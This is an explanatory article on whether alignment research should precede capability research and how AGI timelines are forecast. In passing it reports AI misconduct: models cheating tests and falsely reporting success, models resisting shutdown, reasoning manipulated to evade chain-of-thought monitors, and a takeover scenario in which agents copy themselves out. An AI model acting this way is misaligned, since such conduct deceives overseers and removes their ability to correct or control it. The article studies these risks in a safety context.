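# Whether AI alignment research should come before capability research, and how the arrival of general AI is forecast

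## What alignment research, capability research and general AI mean

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue goals that people intend or that serve people's interests. Capability research is work that mainly makes those systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Some researchers think the field should largely solve alignment before anyone makes AI much more capable. This alignment-first view applies differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Others think the two kinds of research have to advance together, or that holding back capability would do more harm than it prevents.

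The disagreement over whether alignment research should come first is partly about when general AI will arrive. General AI (also AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the twenty-second century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they use the same name for different events.

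### Two kinds of research

Developing cheaper chips is an example of capability research. A chip that does the same calculations for half the money lets a company train a larger model on the same budget, but it does not affect the goals the model acquires. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to imagine the past decade with each of five inputs separately halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, training data, funding and improvements in algorithms. Respondents expected that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most.

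*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is a clear example of alignment research. The team had AI systems try to reduce ten known alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what people want, and used 28 people with AI safety experience as a human baseline. The aim was to remove the failures without reducing the model's abilities, so the team also tested whether it still performed as well in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They acknowledge that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure.

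The two kinds of research also need different evidence. Capability researchers have to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), have to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by hostile users or in conditions that the tests did not cover. Good average performance is weak evidence of alignment because the concern is the worst case.

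Work on false statements is harder to place. Language models sometimes assert things that are untrue, a fault known as hallucination. Users want true answers, so a model that gives more of them fits their intentions better, but it is also simply a more competent model. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, trace the difficulty to three meanings of the word "alignment":

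- Task reliability: a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Nearly any gain in competence then counts as alignment.
- Social judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance: a system is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the real world. The fear is of a very capable system with the wrong objective, which would have reason to hide that objective from people until they could no longer interfere.

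Reducing hallucinations improves a model's task reliability, and often its social judiciousness too, since the model spreads less misinformation. But it may also increase the risk of an AI takeover, because a model with a more accurate picture of its own situation could deceive its overseers more effectively unless its developers add specific countermeasures.

If alignment is a matter of goals, whether a falsehood is a capability problem or an alignment problem should depend on its cause. It is a capability problem if the model lacks the facts, and an alignment problem if the model has the facts but gives a pleasing falsehood because its training rewarded pleasing answers. In practice, one training method may address both. Poor alignment can also limit capability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a company cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, whether for automated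 research or in a product.

### Where the demand for alignment came from

Takeover avoidance is the oldest of these concerns. Jha and colleagues trace it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 spoke of thinking machines able to "outstrip our feeble powers". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, treated it more as an engineering problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He gave the example of a machine that plays a war game. If the rules for victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they need to make sure beforehand that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire".

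In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded in a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk that nobody should expect to invent a method for giving AI good goals only when it is needed and then add it to a finished design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a technical agenda for the problem in 2014, and Jha and colleagues list the agenda among the earliest uses of the term "alignment".

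The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI brought the concern to a much wider group of AI researchers. Its signatories wanted more research into making capable systems do what people want. They did not ask anyone to slow capability research, so a person could accept the whole letter and still reject the view that alignment research should come first. The phrase "AI alignment" dates from about 2016. Companies later applied it to the everyday faults of chatbots, so it now covers hallucination as well as AI takeover.

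### Why general AI has no agreed meaning

Forecasters have to choose a test for general AI before they can forecast it, and they have chosen many different ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, call AGI a family of related concepts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the term only as a loose label for a set of more precise milestones.

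Five milestones matter most for the forecasts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) come from the survey by Grace and colleagues. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls experts and practised forecasters, uses its own milestone, defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) come from the AI Futures Project.

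| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Limit on cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided, better than human workers | Cheaper than the workers | Included |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than the workers | Included |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times the human cost | Excluded |
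| SAR | Research so good that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI | 1% of the company's computing power for research judgement, 5% for coding | Excluded |
| TED-AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; in the model, automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Any tenth of those jobs at once, on half the country's AI computing power | Excluded |

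The respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. The gap is puzzling because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, which makes the two look like the same event, and Grace and colleagues cannot explain it with confidence. Both survey questions told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so actual use of the machines should not account for the gap, although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

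The meaning of HLMI has changed. An older definition, which Sarma and colleagues repeat, required only that AI carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. TED-AI is stricter than that definition because it compares AI with the best experts. But TED-AI is easier to reach than HLMI as defined in the table in one large respect, since it does not require AI to do plumbing, surgery or electrical wiring.

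LEAP's definition also requires the system to be commercially available, and the panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists. A company that reached the required performance in secret would not meet this definition.

SAR is the narrowest of the five, since an AI system could surpass every human AI researcher and still be unable to run a law practice. Forecasters watch for it because recursive self-improvement would then no longer need people. Its definition has also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published in 2025 with a scenario of rapid AI progress, defined SAR as a system that does the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The AI Futures Project has since dropped the requirements for greater speed and numbers, so SAR forecasts made in early 2025 and late 2026 are for different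 milestones.

Forecasters can also differ over which stage of a technology they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to affect society measurably. In American manufacturing, productivity rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

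### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. In full, it is a curve *F*(*t*) that gives the forecaster's probability that the milestone has arrived by each year *t*. The 10% date is the year when *F* reaches 0.1. The median is the year when *F* reaches 0.5, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that year as after it. The mode, or most likely year, is the year in which *F* rises most steeply.

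The most likely year, the median and the average date in a forecast can lie far apart. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI could replace the whole coding staff of an AI company, a milestone called Automated Coder, at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates, but the lopsided shape is common in such forecasts. The probability grows by about eight percentage points a year between mid-2027 and mid-2032, then by an average of less than one point a year until 2085. The most likely year therefore falls before the median. The average date falls after the median, and these figures put it at 2035 at the earliest.

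Someone who has to be ready for an early arrival will look at the 10% date, which was only eighteen months away in Lifland's curve. Half the probability lies before 2032, so that date is not a prediction that nothing will happen earlier. The year in which a scenario takes place is another kind of date. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the pace of the AI 2027 scenario was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and was not a consensus of the group. Around the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than Automated Coder, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030.

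Many timelines are also conditional, and ignoring the condition gives the wrong date. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that its members will recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this happens by 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The panel's conditional chance is 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians taken across many people. The survey respondents who dated HLMI assumed that science would continue without major disruption. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

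A group's timeline also mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to the three points and averaged everyone's curves. The average can look like mild uncertainty that everyone shares, even when individual forecasts are far apart. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the survey's answers. The median expert gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter of the experts put that chance at 1% or less.

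The case for putting alignment research first depends on how soon general AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They judge that companies are not on track to align such a system by then, and conclude that the leading developers should pause or slow down substantially. A later date would weaken that conclusion, even for a reader who shares their fears. Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of research. If general AI is thirty years away, both kinds of research can continue at their present speed and alignment will still finish first. If it is two years away, putting alignment first means delaying general AI by eight years.

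## The case for doing alignment research first

The argument for putting alignment research first has four premises:

1. Making an AI system more capable does not by itself give it the goals people want.
2. If a very capable system has the wrong goals, people may be unable to correct it.
3. Alignment research takes time, and hiring more researchers later cannot make up for all the time lost.
4. People can influence the order in which discoveries arrive.

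Together, these claims support the alignment-first view. Someone who fears misaligned AI can still reject that view, for example because they expect a large effort to solve alignment in the last few years before general AI arrives, or because they doubt that anyone can slow capability research down.

### Capability and goals

Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to write working programs or to make the tests pass by any means. While cheating is too hard for it, it behaves the same way in either case. A more capable agent can find more ways to cheat, so the difference may appear only as its abilities grow.

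Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that such training could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show the danger is more than theoretical.

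Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, where generalising means carrying over to situations unlike those in training. He expects some AI system to become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, while the good behaviour it learned in training fails to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

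His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but those apes ate and mated because of hunger and pleasure. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they kept pursuing those pleasures instead of making reproduction their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without conceiving.

Soares's proposed explanation is that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, because the same logic underlies them all, so training on almost any of them pushes it towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers want, since a competent system can pursue almost any goal. Competence may even undo earlier training. Developers can teach a weak system to let them switch it off, but a stronger one may work out that it cannot achieve its goals once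 it is off.

Soares concedes that the analogy has a weakness, since people can foresee the problem and adjust their training methods, which natural selection could not do. The analogy also rests on a single case, evolution.

AI researchers disagree about what current models' behaviour shows. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil differed over how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Soares gives little weight to a model's good answers to moral questions, because a system can know what people want without having that as its goal. But on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he treated strange drives in current systems as warning signs.

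If strange behaviour is evidence of bad goals, its absence must be some evidence of good ones, though not necessarily equally strong evidence. Suppose a truly aligned model passes a test 95% of the time and a superficially aligned one passes 80% of the time. If the initial probability that a model is truly aligned is 50%, a pass raises it only to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. Ten independent passes would raise it to 85%, so Soares cannot dismiss good behaviour altogether. But independent tests are hard to get, because no safe test gives a model a real opportunity to take over.

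The argument for doing alignment research first assumes only that capability does not guarantee good goals, and the coding example is enough to show how a capable system can lack them. Soares makes the stronger claim that alignment will predictably fail, but he supports it with one analogy and a mechanism that nobody has yet observed in systems as capable as the ones he has in mind.

### Whether people could correct the system

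Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Supporters of the alignment-first view doubt that this method would work for very capable AI, because a system with the wrong goals could resist correction.

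Christiano has described how that might happen. In his scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, AI agents inside a company gain control of it and copy themselves out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the United States government.

Christiano's estimates of the risk refer to different events and conditions:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | Estimate |
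|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within a year | None | 4% |
| September | The same within three years | None | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| November | AI takeover within a year | None | About 10% |
| November | Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year | Development does not slow | About 33% |

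The estimate of about 50% comes from a lecture in Toronto, which Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*. Christiano gave the other two November figures to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026). His estimate of the one-year risk of losing control more than doubled in about two months. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was reacting partly to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These figures are personal judgements, and Christiano wrote in September that his numbers are not based on a precise model.

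The danger depends heavily on how abruptly capability grows. Some of Soares's critics expect that before a small team builds AI able to take over, a government or another large organisation will have a slightly weaker system and be able to stop it. Soares replies that humans broke sharply from earlier trends among animals, and now fly faster and higher and carry far more than any other species. The critics answer that natural selection is a clumsy process, or that people owe their advantage to culture, which already exists and would not give AI a comparable lead, and Soares does not take the argument further.

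Recursive self-improvement could make the growth abrupt even if the evolutionary analogy fails. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers could make more progress in algorithms than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was invented. Developers who had learned to correct one generation of systems would have very little time to check whether their methods worked on the next.

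Rohin Shah, a former colleague of the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving at Google DeepMind, has argued that models will not learn to take over the world. He says developers will mostly train them on tasks that last a week, or at most a month, which is too short for a takeover to be a workable strategy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving called this argument completely wrong. It assumes that a model will not combine what it learned on short tasks into a longer plan, but Soares expects this kind of generalisation.

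### Evidence that may come too late

If people cannot correct a very capable AI system, they cannot safely build one to test whether fears about it are justified. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made this point central to *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October 2026 essay for *Time*. He put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a rough figure meant to convey that researchers have not settled several basic disputes about AI. He does not expect them to do so until it is too late to change course, so he called for a pause in AI development now.

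The main AI companies have plans for aligning superintelligence that Irving considers plausible. But according to Tom Reed's summary of Irving's view, all the evidence for these plans comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. A method that works while people can check a model's reasoning may fail when they can no longer follow it.

Soares admits his own theory has the same inconvenient property. He thinks most of the advance warning has already appeared, so people who are still sceptical will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. This makes the theory hard to test, although he says he could change his mind if we gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI systems passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify those levels, which makes it hard for critics to show that he is wrong.

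The late arrival of evidence doesn't show that AI is dangerous, because a false theory about an unprecedented event could be just as hard to refute beforehand. Irving's argument therefore depends on some other reason to think the risk is substantial, such as the reasons for doubting that greater capability leads to good goals. If there is such a reason, waiting for the disputes to end means accepting the risk in the meantime.

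### Research time that nobody can buy later

Even someone who accepts the danger might prefer to wait. Interest in alignment will grow as general AI approaches, and companies could then hire thousands of people to work on it. Soares has built a simple numerical model to show why this may fail. Suppose that aligning general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research, where a person-year is one year of one person's work. The work falls into two parts:

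- 900 person-years consist of pieces that take one person five years each. Researchers can do these in parallel, so 180 people could finish them all in five years.
- 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. This work is serial: each step depends on the one before, so adding people does not shorten it.

Soares thinks the parallel part would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, with only a tenth of them doing the job correctly, and only half the time. That also comes to 900 useful person-years.

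Four people can complete the four serial pieces in 25 years by working on them at once. In that time, another 36 people can complete the parallel part, at five pieces each. Forty people who all do the job correctly would finish the whole programme in 25 years, and 40,000 would take just as long.

Now suppose that general AI is 26 years away, so that all 1,000 person-years of alignment research would be finished with a year to spare. A team then proposes research that would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but also bring general AI two years closer. The team can fairly say that its work advances alignment much more than capability. But general AI would now arrive after 24 years, when researchers would have put in 996 of the 1,000 person-years (900 plus four times 24) without finishing any of the serial pieces.

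The comparison assumes that other people would have done the parallel work anyway. If nobody else would have, alignment fails in both cases.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *A* be the number of years until general AI, *d* the number of years by which a piece of research brings it closer, and *S* the length of the longest serial piece. If enough people do the parallel work, alignment finishes in time when

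*A* − *d* ≥ *S*.

This condition does not depend on how much parallel work the research contributes, so no amount of parallel work can make up for missing serial time.

The result changes if the serial part is short. With *S* at ten years, the team's research leaves 14 years to spare, and its 900 person-years are a clear gain. It also changes if AI can do serial research faster than people. Suppose that in the last *w* years before general AI, AI systems do this research at *k* times human speed. The condition becomes

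(*A* − *d* − *w*) + *kw* ≥ *S*.

*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* gives the example that a century of progress might take a decade once AI can substitute for human researchers, which would make *k* equal to ten. That example is about technology in general, and alignment might speed up more or less than the average.

| Longest serial piece | Time until general AI | AI help with serial work | Result |
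|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 26 years | None | Finished, one year to spare |
| 25 years | 24 years | None | One year short |
| 10 years | 24 years | None | Finished, 14 years to spare |
| 25 years | 24 years | Ten times human speed for the last six weeks | Just finished |
| 25 years | 3 years | Ten times human speed for the last six weeks | About 21 years short |
| 25 years | 3 years | Ten times human speed for the last two and a half years | Just finished |

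If general AI is decades away, a few weeks of AI help would cancel the harm in Soares's example. If it is three years away, AI would have to be able to do the serial research almost from the start of those three years, while remaining safe enough for people to rely on. An alignment-first policy could create time for this work by stopping capability research once AI reached that level.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) instead suggests that if safety-minded companies cannot get a global pause, they should use up their lead over less careful rivals at the last possible moment, when AI systems on the brink of superintelligence can help with alignment research. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one in that situation. In his examples, AI would have to work at 50 times human speed to fit 25 years of serial research into a six-month lead, or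 150 times for a two-month lead.

Nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. Soares based his guess on the history of science, where a field often builds on flawed concepts until a new generation grows up with them and sees past them. If alignment needs three such rounds, he considers even 25 years optimistic. He thinks developing theories of how minds work is mostly serial, while observing the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel.

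AI systems do not have to wait for a human generation to grow up, and their recent results in mathematics show that they can do some work that used to take years of concentrated thought. But mathematicians can check a proof, and there is no comparable test for a new concept of what makes a mind safe. According to Reed, Irving thinks the largest uncertainty about the arrival of superintelligence is whether models will stay much better at easily checked tasks than at tasks that need judgement, but he also thinks people overestimate this possible obstacle. If he is right, AI may be able to do the serial research, but it may also become dangerous sooner.

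In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's view that alignment is more than a year or two away, even with AI's help. The group thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development.

### Influencing the order of discoveries

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, which Nielsen quotes at length, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of how people might gain the time they need. He argued that someone will probably break a ban on a commercially valuable technology. That may be tolerable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but one breach could be fatal if the technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended differential technological development,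 which means trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted vaccines and diagnostic tests to come before biological weapons.

In that passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten and did not conclude that alignment research should come first. He reasoned that superintelligence could help against other dangers, and that people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Supporters of the alignment-first view can answer that it matters how well prepared people are when they face those dangers.

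Nielsen doubts that superintelligence would necessarily make people safer, since it might help attackers more than defenders, but he finds it at least plausible that people will need it to develop protective technologies. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban can be worth having even if determined people can get around it. Opposition to nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some reactor types without any direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. The Dutch company ASML so dominates the supply of machines for making advanced chips that the United States could restrict China's access by putting pressure on that one company. Nielsen suspects that copying ASML's technology could take well over a decade. If he is right, people have more influence over the order of discoveries than Bostrom thought.

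Nielsen's main criticism is that people often cannot tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. An invader can use a vaccine to protect its own troops while it spreads the disease. Some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously protective, while others call them obviously dangerous. Nielsen concludes that funders should have independent people from different backgrounds reassess such judgements regularly. He still counts successful alignment work as protective, and thinks a society committed to Bostrom's principle would slow or pause capabilities that hurt alignment.

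People can change the order by speeding up alignment research or by slowing capability research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats these as separate factors in developing AI safely, alongside the ability to judge the risk of a given development. A donor can fund more alignment research without anyone's permission. But if much of the work has to be done in sequence, extra funding will not finish it sooner, and only slower capability research will help. Nielsen's best example of successful restraint is physical equipment from a single supplier, which is much harder to copy than an algorithm.

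### Christiano's call for a pause

Christiano proposed a pause in November 2026, mainly because algorithms are easy to copy. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months earlier but spoke as a private citizen. Constantin quotes him as saying "I think they should stop that right now" about improvements to algorithms that spread easily and that thieves could quickly steal. The pause would cover both the initial training of models and their later training by reward.

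Christiano argued that companies need to be able to slow down later, when their models become dangerous. If a company did so with today's security, a rival state might race ahead using models or methods stolen from it. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He thought repairing security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view.

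Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes this as a call to pause until both security and alignment are ready. In the remarks that Constantin quotes, the condition for resuming is better security, which would let companies slow down for as long as alignment needed. Christiano does consider alignment far from ready. By Patel's account, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. In September, Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

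A pause on capability research would also free people to work on alignment. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, and moves the staff to alignment and products. The company would resume training if its example did not lead others to pause. In Soares's model, the extra staff would speed up only the parallel work, but any delay to general AI from the pause would leave more time for the serial work.

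### If other developers do not use the method

Even if researchers find a reliable way to align AI, other developers could still build AI without it. Nielsen calls this the stability problem, and points out that small teams can often match the most advanced AI systems a few years after enormous teams built them. A method for making AI do what its developer intends would also help a developer with hostile intentions.

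One way to get companies to adopt alignment methods is to make aligned systems more useful than unaligned ones and no more expensive to build. Most companies would then want one, but this would not persuade a developer who wants a system without safeguards. The approach would also fail if the alignment method made AI much slower or more expensive.

Another answer is that aligned systems could keep the others in check. According to the strategy-stealing assumption, an aligned system with similar resources can copy any strategy an unaligned one uses to gain money or power. Not every system would then have to be aligned, just as a country can enforce its laws without every company being honest. But developers will probably limit the first aligned systems and make them accept human correction. A rival without those limits might act faster or use methods the aligned systems cannot.

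Adoption also takes time. If researchers need 25 years to find a method and the major developers need three more to adopt it, general AI has to be at least 28 years away for the method to be in use when it arrives. States may have to agree on a slowdown to get that time. Lifland argues that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the many years of slowdown that alignment requires, so making the risk very small probably depends on international coordination.

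An alignment method would therefore not be enough unless developers widely adopted it or there were some way to restrain those who refused. But the objection does not make the method less necessary, because until one exists, even developers who all wanted to build very capable AI safely would have no reliable way to do so.

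## The case for developing alignment and capability together

The leading AI companies largely accept that nobody yet has a reliable way to align very capable AI, but they doubt that researchers can find one while capability stands still. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's concrete progress on alignment had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This monitoring only became useful once capability researchers had built models that reason in writing.

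Supporters of joint development argue that some failures appear only in capable models, that early theory may fit the wrong kind of system, that careful developers need frontier models (the most capable of their day) to have influence, and that capable AI can itself do alignment research.

### Failures that appear only in capable models

Some safety problems, such as a model hiding its plans, cannot be studied in models too weak to make plans. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains why the company was founded, argues that many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also need capable models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, which is little use if neither can argue well.

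OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that earlier models had not and that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. When it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

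Failures also seem to become more common as tasks get harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, collects company results on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts.

Researchers can study many alignment failures without a frontier model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* first studied deception in a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and other failures in models with at most about seven billion. The fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The deception was of a simple kind, in which the model says something it knows to be false when someone pressures it. The paper suggests that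 harder failures may appear only when a model works for days.

The argument is therefore strongest for failures that appear when models work independently for a long time. It also depends on a period when models are capable enough to show a failure but still too weak to make it irreversible. OpenAI's long-running model fell within such a period. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that in the worst case AI might look safe until very powerful systems existed, which would mean there was no such period.

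OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* links the company's policy to its forecast of how general AI will arrive. OpenAI once expected a sudden leap, so it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2 as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. If progress is sudden after all, the lessons from earlier systems will not carry over.

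### Theory for the wrong kind of system

The essay *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* is by someone who gave up research on AI strategy. The writer kept finding that each conclusion depended on what general AI would look like, and that one wrong assumption could make a whole paper meaningless. Anthropic similarly worries that researchers who work "from the armchair alone" may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

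A reader of the essay compared two schedules. In the first, researchers have ten years before general AI arrives but must wait eight to see the kind of system that will become it. In the second, they have six years and can study that kind of system throughout. If a year of research without such a system is worth a fraction *v* of a year with one, the first schedule is worth 8*v* + 2 years and the second is worth 6. The slower schedule is therefore better when *v* is more than one half. Soares's model of serial research in effect sets *v* at one. Someone who thinks early theory is nearly worthless might set it at 0.1, which makes the slower schedule worth only 2.8 years.

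The comparison also assumes that faster capability research now would give researchers more time to work with the right kind of system. Another reader disputed this. Early capability research can spread progress over more years if something else, such as the supply of computing power, limits when general AI arrives. But if capability research is the main limit, speeding it up brings general AI closer and leaves fewer years for alignment research.

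In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that alignment methods do not always carry over from one system to another. AI agents had used two small models to develop methods for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The team had tested only that method, with a simple way of scoring, and suspected that its own set-up was at fault.

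This result supports the argument about early theory but weakens the case for relying on experiments with today's models, because general AI may differ from them at least as much as Claude Sonnet 4 differs from a small model. Chain-of-thought monitoring may already face this problem. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

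Another reader of the essay compared AI to an engine and thought most capability experiments show only whether a design works, while understanding why would require sensors inside the engine. The essay's writer replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that does not exist yet. The history of steam power supports this reply, since working steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. But once an engine exists, people can study it without building a larger one. Another reader thought researchers with powerful language models already had plenty to do without further advances.

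### Influence at the frontier

A careful company that falls behind has only outdated models to study, and its rivals may take less notice of it. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety written from within Anthropic, therefore treats keeping up with capability as part of the company's safety work. Pachocki similarly says that OpenAI decided to seek far more computing power because it thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of general AI.

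This works only if other companies copy the careful developer's safeguards, the benefit outweighs any speed the developer adds to the race, and the developer stays careful under competition. OpenAI offers some evidence of influence. It says its Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling severe risks, helped inspire safety commitments that 16 leading AI companies signed, but it doesn't show what those companies would have promised without its example.

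Competition can weaken a company's commitments, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's new safety policy, Anthropic dropped this promise. The company argued that some commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, and that falling behind would be bad for safety. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public plan for safety work.

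Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic's reason for staying at the frontier had become a reason to give up its promise to stop. If a company loses influence by falling behind, it cannot easily set an example by slowing down. It can still press for rules that bind everyone, and governments may take its warnings more seriously if it builds the most capable models.

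### AI systems as alignment researchers

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an aligned AI system "that can help us solve all other alignment problems". The plan works only if AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and if people can tell good results from bad ones. Two experiments in 2026 tested parts of this plan.

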